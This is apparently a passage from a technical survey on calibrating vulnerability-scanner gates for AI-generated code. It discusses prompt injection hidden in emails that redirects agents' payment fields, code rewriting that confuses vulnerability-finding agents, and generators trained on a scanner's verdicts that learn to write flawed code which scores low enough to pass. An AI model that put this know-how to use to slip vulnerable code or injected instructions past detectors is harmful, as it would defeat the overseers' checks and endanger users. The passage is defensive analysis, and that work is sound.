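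Much more capable systems are also sensitive to rewriting. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that search a whole codebase and must produce an input that triggers a vulnerability. They noticed that an agent could succeed on one version of a project and fail on the next, even though the developers' changes were ordinary maintenance that left the code's behavior and the flaw the same.

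Zhu and colleagues collected 21 common kinds of rewriting from the histories of real projects and applied them to other code. They checked the results with each project's own tests and confirmed that the original flaw was still there. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 36.8% on the rewritten code. Averaged over six combinations of models and agent software, success fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol four times the budget still left a gap of about 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to protect software from attackers' agents, but the same rewriting could hide flaws from defenders' agents.

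The fall in success is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the test used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved on the original code. If success varies between versions partly by chance, starting from versions the agent solved makes almost any change look harmful. In a small test on four tasks, applying some of the edits in reverse also reduced success, which is what this selection effect would produce. Writing a working input is also harder than flagging a function, so an agent that failed might still have given the code a high suspicion score.

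### A frozen threshold under changed attacks

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a change of attack can affect a threshold, though for a different kind of detector. It studies language-model agents that act by filling in the fields of tool calls, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. An attacker may hide text in an email so that the agent pays the wrong account. The detector scores each field by how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it, and allows the field if the score is below a threshold. The aim was for at most 2% of fields naming a recipient or account to be both manipulated and allowed.

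A threshold was set using one form of attack and left unchanged when the attack took a form that lacked the detector's main clue. The detector had ranked a manipulated field above a clean one 76% of the time, but with the new form this fell to 39%, which is worse than guessing. With the old threshold, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case.

Recalibrating on examples of the changed attack reduced violations to 0.04%. But because the score was now nearly random, the system had to block or alter 84% of harmless fields. A better score reduced that share to 64% against attacks that disguised their text without removing it. A scanner gate with nearly random scores would also have to block much of the harmless code.

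The threshold that failed in the experiment was a fixed rule modelled on another system, so the result doesn't show that conformal thresholds fail whenever a team leaves them unchanged. The recalibrated method also set separate thresholds for different types of field, so the comparison changed two things at once. In eight other tests with new attacks or models, Rahman and colleagues kept their separate conformal thresholds unchanged, and violations never exceeded the 2% limit. All the tests replayed recorded agent runs, so neither the agents nor the attackers could respond when the system blocked a field.

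Recalibration also requires labelled examples of the new attack, so a team can recalibrate only after finding some. The new guarantee then covers only attacks that resemble those examples, and an attacker can adapt to the new threshold just as to the old one.

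## Repeated drafts and training against the scanner

A code generator can get vulnerable code past a scanner even when nobody intends it. Many coding tools ask a language model for a draft, scan it, and ask for another if the scanner flags it. The tool keeps the first draft that passes, much as an evader keeps the first edit that works. The 5% guarantee covers a vulnerable function that the scanner scores once, but a loop gives the same task many chances to produce vulnerable code that the scanner misses.

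### Ten tries at a 5% gate

Suppose every draft that a model writes for certain tasks is vulnerable, and a single draft passes the gate 5% of the time on average. Let p be the chance that one draft of a particular task passes, so the average of p across tasks is 5%. If each draft of a task passes or fails independently with that chance, the probability that at least one of N drafts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

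At one extreme, all drafts of a task have the same outcome, so p is 1 for 5% of tasks and 0 for the rest. The chance that a vulnerable draft gets through then stays at 5%, however many drafts are tried. At the other extreme, p is 5% for every task. All ten drafts then fail to get through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so at least one vulnerable draft gets through 40.1% of the time.

Any other spread of p with a 5% average gives a result between these two. The result is at least 5% because (1 − p)^N is never more than 1 − p, so the formula is never less than p. The formula also rises more slowly as p grows, so variation in p around 5% can only bring the average below 40.1%.

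| Tries | Drafts share one fate | A tenth of tasks pass half the time, the rest never | Every draft has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 10.0% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

A loop can do worse than 40% if it gives the generator the scanner's findings, because later drafts may then be more likely to pass than the first.

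Retrying also raises the residual risk, which is the share of passing code that is vulnerable. Suppose a model writes only vulnerable drafts for 10% of tasks and only safe drafts for the rest, and the scanner passes 5% of vulnerable drafts and 70% of safe ones. The residual risk is then 0.8% with one try per task and 4.3% with up to ten independent tries. Nearly all the tasks with safe drafts pass within a few tries, but the loop makes about eight tries on average for each task with vulnerable drafts, which gives vulnerable code more chances to pass.

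### Retrying, choosing and training

A tool can generate ten drafts and choose the one with the lowest suspicion score, instead of stopping at the first draft that passes. *SPLASH* states this as a formal task. The lowest of ten scores is below the passing threshold t exactly when at least one of them is. If every draft is vulnerable, choosing the lowest-scoring of ten drafts therefore lets vulnerable code through exactly as often as ten retries without feedback.

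Choosing the lowest-scoring draft can improve security when some drafts are safe and the scanner gives them lower scores than the vulnerable ones. If the scores don't separate a task's safe drafts from its vulnerable ones, the chosen draft is as likely to be vulnerable as any other, but much more likely to pass.

Training the generator on the scanner's verdicts changes every draft it writes, so the 5% miss rate may no longer apply even to the first draft. Suppose 400 of a generator's 1,000 drafts are vulnerable and the scanner passes 20 of them. After training, the generator writes properly fixed code for 300 of those 400 tasks. For the other 100, it writes code with the same flaw in a form that scores low enough to pass. It now produces a quarter as much vulnerable code, but the number of vulnerable programs that pass rises from 20 to 100, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 100%.

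### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Nobody appears to have measured how a calibrated scanner's miss rate grows with the number of drafts. The closest experiments test whether programs work, not whether they are secure.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise faulty solutions to 30 short Python problems three times in a row. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of its programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. The share that had been correct at some point kept rising and reached 85.3%. The experiment forced the model to revise even correct programs, so it shows what can happen without a good stopping rule and may not apply to every repair loop.

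Three language models also judged the revisions, each set to accept 70% of them. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 tended to accept the same wrong programs. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they accept exactly the same wrong programs, though the uncertainty interval runs from 0.10 to 0.94. DeepSeek-Coder's errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger Qwen model, but 24% of the programs it accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the Qwen model.

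Adding a second scanner makes a team's loop less safe than expected if the two scanners tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of vulnerable programs that each scanner accepts, both accept a share f₁f₂ + D, where D measures how far their errors coincide beyond chance. Two scanners with independent errors that each pass 5% of vulnerable drafts would both pass only 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.64, D is 0.64 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3%, so both would pass 3.3%. Over ten independent vulnerable drafts with the same chance of passing, at least one would get through about 28% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

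Errors can also spread from the generator to the checker. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write 64 programs per task and chose the one that did best on tests written by a language model. They then added a false statement to the task description, such as that a list is sorted, without changing what the program had to do. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on one set of Python problems, the share of tasks where the chosen program was correct fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. The share where at least one of the 64 programs was correct but a wrong one was chosen rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. The false statement also affected the test writer, so fewer of its tests used inputs that contradicted the statement.

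More drafts did not solve the problem. In one setting, selection succeeded on 77.0% of tasks. The rate was 76.7% with more drafts, 78.0% with more tests of the same kind, and 81.8% with a separate robustness check that did not rely on the false statement. Still, choosing among 64 programs worked better than taking the first one in all 11 combinations of model and dataset.

A security scanner could fail in the same way. If a comment claims that the caller has already checked an input, the generator may leave out a necessary check and a language-model scanner may accept the omission. Further drafts would probably leave out the check too. Neither experiment shows how often this happens, because neither used vulnerability labels or a threshold calibrated to a promised miss rate, and most of the models were small.

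### Do generators learn security or the analyser's patterns?

A generator can reduce an analyser's alerts by writing safer code or by avoiding the patterns that the rules match. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest, largely as a hypothesis, that reported gains in secure code generation may come partly from avoiding these patterns. In one of their examples, a program unpacks data from a request header with a Python function that can run commands hidden in the data. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flags the program, but CodeQL misses it because an error-handling block interrupts its tracking of the data. Training that rewards a generator only for avoiding CodeQL alerts would therefore not discourage this code.

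Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, provide the best evidence for the argument, although they fed alerts back to models instead of training on them. They tested four methods on three models, using 73 Python tasks on which analysers tend to raise alerts. In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and triggered no alert rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to a separate language-model judge, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

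For one method, they also tracked what happened to individual alerts across three sets of tasks. The table covers cases where the original program worked but was insecure, and the new program still worked and no longer triggered the alert.

| Model | New program is secure | New program is still insecure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 |

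Some programs in the last column may have lost the flaw behind the alert and kept an unrelated one, so these counts are upper limits on hidden flaws. Hidden flaws also explain only part of the contrast between 12 gains and two. On the 73 tasks, between 39% and 52% of the working programs that analysers flagged were already secure, so clearing their alerts could not make them safer. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with each of two human experts on just over 70% of a sample, though the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

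Other large gaps are even harder to interpret. According to *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from a method called PromSec as secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and functional when judged by all the analysers and tests together. Analysers often rate broken code as secure, so much of this gap may come from broken code rather than hidden flaws. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that some techniques delete the code related to the vulnerability.

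The best evidence against the argument comes from training on a scanner's verdicts. Some systems use a static analyser, such as Bandit in *SecureCodeRL* (2026). Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used a learned scanner that missed 19% of vulnerable code on average across four test sets. Their system, SecCoderX, rewarded drafts that the scanner classified as secure. Empty code would always pass, so SecCoderX also penalised drafts much shorter than the original model's and favoured drafts with a structure similar to the original model's.

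The table compares SecCoderX with two earlier training methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. CyberSecEval checks programs against written patterns, while CWEval runs them.

| Version of the model | Safe on CyberSecEval | Safe on CWEval | Functionality score on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4% | 32.8% | 59.1% |
| ProSec | 71.7% | 14.6% | 24.4% |
| SafeCoder | 70.2% | 18.6% | 39.7% |
| SecCoderX | 68.7% | 42.0% | 56.5% |

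ProSec and SafeCoder scored better on the pattern check but worse when the programs were run, as the argument predicts. However, they broke many programs, which CWEval probably counts as unsafe. SecCoderX improved on both benchmarks, so its gain doesn't come only from avoiding patterns. On CWEval's 119 tasks, it produced 11 more safe programs with this model, six more with a larger Qwen model, and one more with CodeLlama.

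Training against a scanner can therefore make code safer, but a gate depends on how the scanner scores the vulnerabilities that remain, which neither benchmark measures. This could be tested directly by collecting vulnerable drafts from before and after training, labeled independently of the scanner, and comparing how many score below the same t.

### Calibrating the whole loop

A team can restore the guarantee by calibrating the whole loop, with the task as the unit, much as joint-CRC calibrates its selection step. For a loop that makes up to ten tries without feedback, the procedure is:

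1. Generate and score ten drafts for each calibration task.
2. Check the drafts in order of score, starting from the lowest, until one turns out to be vulnerable. Record its score.
3. Keep the n tasks with at least one vulnerable draft, and set t to the k-th smallest recorded score, with k computed from n as before.

The loop can accept a vulnerable draft only if at least one vulnerable draft scores below t. This happens on at most 5% of new tasks that produce a vulnerable draft, by the usual rank argument. The rule is conservative because the loop may accept a safe draft and stop before it reaches a vulnerable one that scores below t.

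Basic conformal risk control requires an error that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The more natural error, which records only whether the draft that the loop accepts is vulnerable, can violate this requirement. Suppose the first draft is safe and scores 0.20, and the second is vulnerable and scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, the loop accepts the safe draft, but with a stricter threshold of 0.15, it rejects that draft and accepts the vulnerable one. A tool that always picks the lowest-scoring draft avoids this problem because its choice doesn't depend on the threshold.

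How much stricter the threshold must be depends on how similar the drafts are. If they all pass or all get stopped together, the threshold hardly changes. If they are all vulnerable, independent and equally likely to pass, each may pass only 0.5% of the time to keep the chance that at least one of ten passes at 5%, so the gate will stop much more safe code. The team doesn't need to know how similar the drafts are, because the calibration drafts reflect it.

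If the generator receives the scanner's alarms, its later drafts depend on the threshold t, so saved drafts no longer show what the loop would do at another threshold. The simplest solution is to keep the whole loop unchanged, including t, and count its failures on new tasks. Counting drafts instead of tasks would badly overstate the evidence. One stopping rule that Gao and colleagues tested accepted no wrong programs across 30 tasks, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 9.5%. Treating the 1,877 revisions that passed the check as independent would have lowered that bound to 0.16%.

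The new guarantee holds only while the loop stays the same. Raising the limit from 10 tries to 20 could increase a 5% failure rate to 9.8%. A new generator writes different drafts, so the team needs new labels and scores. After a scanner update, a loop with feedback has to run again. A loop without feedback can reuse its saved drafts, but a different vulnerable draft may now have the lowest score, and someone may have to check more drafts.

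### When new code depends on old verdicts

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) uses the term "feedback covariate shift" for shifts in which new inputs depend on earlier data. In a code loop, the calibration scores determine t, and t determines which drafts the generator has to replace. The earlier bound, α + TV(P, Q), does not apply to the resulting code, because its proof requires new code to be independent of the calibration set.

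*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to many rounds of feedback. It proves that suitable weights can restore the guarantee even when each new case depends on all the previous ones. The weights reflect how probable the data would be in each possible order, so the general method requires the full probability distribution. It also has to consider every order, and 20 cases can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. The practical versions assume that the method of choosing each input is known and that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

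*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit how much a new generator differs from the old one. Suppose that, for any task, the new generator is at most β times as likely as the old one to write any given program. If the tasks and the gate stay the same, the new failure rate is at most β times the old one. With β = 2, a rate of 1% could rise to at most 2%. The method uses calibration data from the old generator to choose β, then rejects some of the new generator's outputs to stay within that limit.

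Simply estimating the risk of several new generators and deploying the most ambitious one that looks safe would void the guarantee, because this favours generators whose estimated risk is too low by chance. The experiments cover medical questions, active learning (in which a model chooses which data to label next) and molecule design, but not code. Long programs could make the limit hard to use. If a new model gives each of a program's 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the whole program becomes about 145 times as likely.

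## When the calibration labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the 499 calibration functions are vulnerable and typical of vulnerable code. In practice, a team knows only that some label source, such as a patch record or a static analyser, marked them as vulnerable. The rank argument therefore bounds the miss rate only for code that this source would mark, not for real vulnerabilities that it fails to mark. joint-CRC has the same limitation because its security labels come from a static analyser.

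### Vulnerabilities that the source overlooks

Suppose the source identifies a share r of real vulnerabilities. The gate misses at most α of those, and in the worst case it misses all the others. The true miss rate can therefore reach

rα + (1 − r).

With r = 0.6 and α = 0.05, this is 0.03 + 0.40, or 43%.

The formula assumes that everything the source marks as vulnerable really is vulnerable, that r is the same for new code, and that the identified vulnerabilities in new code are exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

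The 43% is an upper limit. If the gate passes a share u of the overlooked vulnerabilities, the limit becomes rα + (1 − r)u. A team that labelled a random 60% of its vulnerabilities because it ran out of time would have u = 5% and keep its 5% miss rate. If the overlooked vulnerabilities pass as often as safe code does, 70% of the time, the miss rate is 31%. A rate this high is more likely when the team trained its scanner on labels from the same source, because the training examples then included overlooked vulnerabilities marked as safe.

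The team can't estimate r from the calibration set, because the overlooked functions aren't in it. It needs a second source of labels that finds different flaws. If auditors find 50 vulnerabilities in a sample of code and the usual source had marked 30 of them, r is about 60%. This estimate is too high if both sources tend to overlook the same flaws.

### Safe code marked as vulnerable

The opposite error, labelling safe functions as vulnerable, usually makes the gate stricter. Suppose 100 of the 499 calibration functions are actually safe. The threshold is the 25th-lowest score, so at most 24 of those 100 can score below it. If they score like other safe code, the gate flags at least roughly three quarters of all safe code, however good the scanner is. Under the same assumption, if a share c of the calibration set is safe, the false-alarm rate is at least about 1 − α/c.

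The miss rate can exceed α only if the mislabelled functions tend to score higher than the real vulnerabilities. Even then, the miss rate is at most about α/(1 − c), which is 6.25% in this example. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves a general version of this result for guarantees that hold separately for each label. Label errors can raise or lower coverage, depending on the scores.

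### Patch records

Many public datasets start from a commit that fixed a reported vulnerability and label every function the commit changed as vulnerable. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced one such dataset, describes three kinds of labeling error. The flaw may be spread over several functions, the function may have changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, or the change may be irrelevant to the flaw, such as new spacing.

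*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example of wrong labels from the compression library Zstandard. One fix changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset marks all four as vulnerable, but only one could write past the end of a buffer. The commit just added logging calls to the other three.

Zhang and Chen audited all 35,849 functions marked as vulnerable in three datasets of C and C++ code. An agent running Claude Opus 5 rebuilt each old program, tried to trigger a fault, and compared the result with the fixed version. The agent could reject a label only if its attack executed the disputed code without triggering a fault and it could explain from the source why the function was not at fault.

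| Dataset | Label confirmed | Label rejected | Undecided or untested | Lowest false-alarm rate at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% | 88% |
| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% | 53% |
| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% | no lower limit |

The last column is calculated from 1 − α/c, where c is the rejected share. It assumes that the mislabelled functions score like other safe code, which is doubtful for a scanner trained on the same labels. When Zhang and Chen rescored LineVul on corrected BigVul labels without retraining it, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 90.7% to 46.7%, while the share of vulnerable functions it found stayed at about 81%. LineVul had apparently learned to flag the mislabelled functions about as often as the real vulnerabilities. Mislabelled functions that score like real vulnerabilities would barely lower the threshold, but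 reviewers would still get alarms on similar safe code.

Two of the paper's authors judged 581 cases without first seeing the agent's decisions, and agreed with at least 90% of those decisions in every group. But these reviewers had helped define the criteria. Also, "confirmed" includes faults that attackers may be unable to reach.

Earlier audits used small samples, and their results varied widely. *DiverseVul* found that 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels were correct, while *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found 39%. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found about 54%, according to the error rate quoted from it in *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024). The results differ partly because the studies defined a correct label differently. *DiverseVul* counted a label as wrong if nobody could recognise the flaw from the function alone, while the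 *Data Quality* study counted such labels as correct.

According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), PrimeVul's labels are cleaner because its creators kept a function only if it was the only function the fix changed, or if the vulnerability's public description matched it. This filter probably drops many flaws whose fixes span several functions, so the cleaner labels may come with a lower r.

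None of these audits measures r, because they checked only functions marked as vulnerable, not the far larger number marked as safe. Patch records cannot include flaws that nobody has reported yet. Zhang and Chen also found that 2,707 of 25,807 distinct functions marked as vulnerable are marked as safe elsewhere in the three datasets.

The recorded weakness types can be wrong too, which matters for a team that calibrates each type separately. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), reviewers examined 564 suspicious records from the US National Vulnerability Database and confirmed that 434 had the wrong type. Most often, the record named the flaw's consequence instead of its cause. The Zstandard flaw was recorded as a race condition, but Zhang and Chen found a missing size check. In a group of only 19 race conditions, one misfiled function with the lowest score would set the threshold.

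### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Risse and colleagues found that for more than 90% of the functions in popular datasets, nobody can tell whether the function is vulnerable without seeing the surrounding code. As in the earlier buffer example, the answer often depends on what the callers pass in. One function in their study divides an array into parts and crashes only if a caller passes zero as the number of parts.

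A label source that has access only to the function must therefore assume either that callers check the inputs they pass, which leads it to miss real flaws, or that they don't, which leads it to mark safe code as vulnerable. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), missing context from other functions is a major cause of false alarms in both language-model and traditional tools.

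Scanners can still score well on such datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it scored about as well as leading scanners. High scores may therefore come from the words used in the marked functions.

### Static analysers

A static analyser misses every flaw that its rules don't cover. *Data and Context Matter* notes that some public datasets, including VDISC and D2A, take their labels from traditional detection tools. In the *Data Quality* study, correcting the labels cut models' measured precision by 80% on D2A, compared with 50% on BigVul and 29% on Devign.

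*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), an earlier version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, shows how much analysers disagree. For one set of generated Python programs, CodeQL rated 98.8% as secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Analysers can also disagree about whether a change improves security. With two of the models, Bearer rated PromSec's code as less secure than the original model's, while Bandit rated it as more secure.

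Dai and colleagues also checked a small sample by hand. Their published counts cover 42 programs, although the text mentions 44.

| Label source | Vulnerable programs identified | Safe programs marked vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

All the code that CodeQL labeled vulnerable was vulnerable, but its r was about 10%, so a gate calibrated on its labels could miss up to 91% of real vulnerabilities. The last two rows show language models that judged the code without special training. Llama's r was 100% only because it labeled everything vulnerable, so its labels don't help distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

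### Language-model judges

Newer models also mark too much code as vulnerable when given only the code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, 2026) tested three general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, on 400 vulnerable and 400 safe examples. The models marked 88% to 91% of the vulnerable examples as vulnerable, but also 62% to 76% of the safe ones.

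A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 95.5% of the time after training on examples from the same dataset. The researchers then tested this trained judge on 142 Python samples that language models had written and people had labelled. The table compares it with CodeQL and with ICD, a rule-based detector. The last column is calculated as rα + (1 − r), which assumes someone has already removed the safe code from each tool's list.

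| Label source | Accuracy | Vulnerable samples identified | Safe samples marked vulnerable | Highest miss rate at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 83.8% | 47 of 60 | 10 of 82 | 26% |
| ICD | 60.6% | 41 of 60 | 37 of 82 | 35% |
| CodeQL | 43.0% | 20 of 60 | 41 of 82 | 68% |

ICD's accuracy looks poor, since calling every sample safe would have been right 57.7% of the time, but ICD still identified two thirds of the vulnerable samples. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to r. With only 60 vulnerable samples, the judge's true r could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 87%. The human labels weren't fully independent of language models, because the researchers used several to cross-check them.

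Safe code would make up much more of the judge's list in an ordinary codebase. If 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a judge with these error rates flags about 16 of them as vulnerable, along with about 120 safe functions. Reviewers can remove the safe ones by checking the 136 flagged functions, but they would have to read the other 864 to find the four vulnerable functions the judge missed.

Judges do much better when they have evidence to compare. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a judge used a program's runtime behaviour to decide whether an attack had triggered the intended flaw. It recognised 97.2% of the successful attacks, and 99.1% of those it accepted were genuine. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge that could compare each finding with a known vulnerability agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 findings. Both tasks are easier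 than deciding whether a function contains any flaw at all, so the figures are not estimates of r.

### Human review

Nearly all these checks treat human judgement as the truth, but experts disagree with each other. Zhang and Chen compared the labels from Risse and colleagues with those from the *Data Quality* study on the 70 BigVul functions that both had examined. The labels matched for 77% of the functions, compared with about 49% expected by chance.

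Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability. Zhang and Chen's agent differed from Risse and colleagues on 21 of 92 BigVul functions. In 17 of these, the agent had confirmed a function as vulnerable that Risse and colleagues called secure. They attributed the reported flaw to another function in the same commit in seven cases, and judged that the commit was not a security fix in the other ten. A team has to settle such questions before it calibrates, because its 5% guarantee applies only to the definition of a vulnerability that its reviewers used.

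Checking a calibration set by running the code is now affordable. The VulValidate audit cost about $60,000, or less than $2 per function, so checking 499 functions would cost under $1,000. The check would remove much of the safe code mislabelled as vulnerable, but it would not add vulnerabilities that the original source overlooked.

### Correcting for known errors

In some idealised settings, conformal prediction covers the true label even when the calibration labels are noisy, as *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves. A team that knows its error rate can also undo the excess caution that mislabelled safe code causes. Let N(t) be the share of calibration functions that score below t, V(t) the share of real vulnerabilities that do, and S(t) the share of safe code that does. If a share c of the calibration functions is safe and scores like other safe code, then

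N(t) = (1 − c)V(t) + cS(t), so V(t) = (N(t) − cS(t)) / (1 − c).

The team can measure N and S and choose the t at which V(t) is 5%. Suppose this t is 0.30 and 70% of safe code scores below it. With c = 20%, N(0.30) is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70%, or 18%. The right threshold is therefore around the 90th-lowest of the 499 scores instead of the 25th, which lowers the false-alarm rate from at least 75% to 30%. A proven guarantee also needs a margin for sampling error.

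*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) applies the same idea to any number of labels. It assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true label, not on the input. This assumption fails for labels taken from patch records, because the mislabeled functions are ones that somebody changed during a security fix.

The correction can then do harm. Suppose the mislabelled functions score exactly like real vulnerabilities, as LineVul's results suggest they might. Ordinary calibration would still give a 5% miss rate. But at t = 0.30 the formula gives a negative miss rate, which is a sign that its assumption is wrong. A team that followed the formula anyway would raise the threshold until it gave 5%, and the true miss rate would then be between 18% and 24%.

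### Errors that depend on the flaw

Much of the theory concerns labels that flip at random, which can make a method too cautious. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) studies methods that limit the share of wrong predictions among the cases a system selects. For a scanner gate, the selected cases would be the functions that pass, and this share would be the residual risk. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, random flips between two labels leave the true share of errors below the target.

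Overlooked vulnerabilities have the opposite effect, because they can only lower the count. If the label source identifies 60% of the vulnerabilities in code the scanner passed, a team that counts 9 in every 10,000 functions actually has 15.

Even knowing r isn't enough to determine the miss rate, because r usually varies with the type of flaw. Suppose real vulnerabilities are half injection flaws and half race conditions, and the source identifies 90% of the injection flaws and 30% of the race conditions. Then r is 60% overall, and injection flaws make up three quarters of the calibration set. If the gate misses 2% of injection flaws and 14% of race conditions, its miss rate is 5% on the calibration mix and 8% on the real one.

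If the team knows both rates, it can weight each race condition three times as heavily as an injection flaw, as in the earlier reweighting method. This works only if the race conditions the source finds have similar scores to the ones it misses, which is unlikely if it finds only the obvious ones. If the source never finds a type of flaw, the team has to get examples elsewhere, for instance from formal proofs, which have exposed vulnerabilities that ordinary tools missed.

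## Logical errors that scanners do not score

A refund function can compile, run, match no known bad pattern, and still pay out money the shop doesn't owe. The guarantee's last premise is that the calibration labels cover the errors that matter, but errors like this are hard to label and to score because whether the code is wrong depends on what somebody wanted it to do.

### Three kinds of logical error

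Suppose a customer used a discount code to buy an item listed at €100 for €60. The shop's refund function could go wrong in three ways:

- **Missing check.** The function never asks whose order it is, so any logged-in customer can send the €60 to their own account.
- **Wrong rule.** The function limits refunds to the list price instead of the amount paid, so the customer gets €100 back.
- **Functional error without security consequences.** The refund is correct, but the confirmation email shows the wrong date.

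A vulnerability scanner should flag the first two and ignore the third. Even a perfect scanner therefore passes programs that don't work, as the security-only version of joint-CRC did about a third of the time. A nuisance can also become a vulnerability, as when someone finds a way to request a refund with a one-cent rounding error a million times.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies flaws by what they violate. A buffer overflow violates memory safety and an SQL injection misuses a database, but a business-logic flaw breaks only the application's own policy. The paper's example comes from Graylog, a log-management program where ordinary users may create access tokens only for their own accounts. The vulnerable version checked the permissions of the user making the request, but created the token for whichever user the request named. Someone who named an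 administrator got a token with the administrator's powers. The server's reply looked the same as its reply to a legitimate request, so only the relation between the two users revealed the attack.

Yang and colleagues collected 132 such flaws, disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, and removed names and other clues to the software's identity. They gave six language-model agents 20 minutes and $5 per attempt to find and exploit each one. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1% of attempts, and all six together solved 63 of the 132. Restoring the clues for 20 of the flaws raised success from 21.3% to 40.8%, so results on well-known software probably overstate how well agents find new flaws.

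In a further test on ten hard flaws with a larger budget, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra has no score because all 20 of its attempts were blocked. None of these figures measures a gate's miss rate, since the agents had to carry out an attack rather than flag suspicious code.

### One line under two specifications

Two clinics use this line to decide who may open a patient's record:

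`return record if user.is_staff else deny()`

A line of code that lets any member of staff open any patient's record is correct at a clinic that allows this because anyone may have to help in an emergency. The same line is a privacy breach at a clinic where only the people treating a patient may open that patient's record.

The clinics could run identical copies of the whole program, and a scanner that sees only code gives both copies the same score. If the score is below t, the gate misses a vulnerability at clinic B, and otherwise it raises a false alarm at clinic A. Reading more of the code or training on more data would not let the scanner avoid both errors.

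Real projects often contain hints about the intended rule, such as comments, tests or policy documents. A scanner that reads them can do better, but it then uses part of a specification as well as the code.

A coverage guarantee can hold despite this ambiguity, but the gate may then have to stop many safe functions. Suppose 30 of every 100 vulnerable functions are of this kind, and the same code also occurs, in the same proportions, in places where it is safe. To miss at most 5 of the 100, the gate can pass at most 5 of the 30, so it must stop at least 25 of them, or 83%. The safe copies have the same scores, so the gate also stops at least 83% of those, however good the scanner is.

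If the label source omits these flaws, the calibration avoids that drawback, but the true miss rate can reach 33.5% by the formula in the section on labels.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with a written rule for how a program should behave, no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program follows it. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this in 1953, which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

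No algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys the rule "never refund more than the customer paid." The argument is the same as for program equivalence. Suppose a program silently runs another program P and then refunds twice the payment. It breaks the rule if and only if P stops, and no algorithm can decide for every P whether it stops.

The theorem rules out a procedure that is general, exact and certain to finish. Giving up any one of these requirements leaves useful options:

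- A tool can require every refund to come directly after a comparison with the amount paid. It accepts only programs that obey the rule, but it rejects some correct programs written in another way.
- A tool can handle only a limited class of programs, such as those without unbounded loops.
- A person or a prover can try to prove the rule for one particular program, though the attempt may fail.
- A scanner can make mistakes at a known rate. A 5% miss rate doesn't conflict with the theorem.

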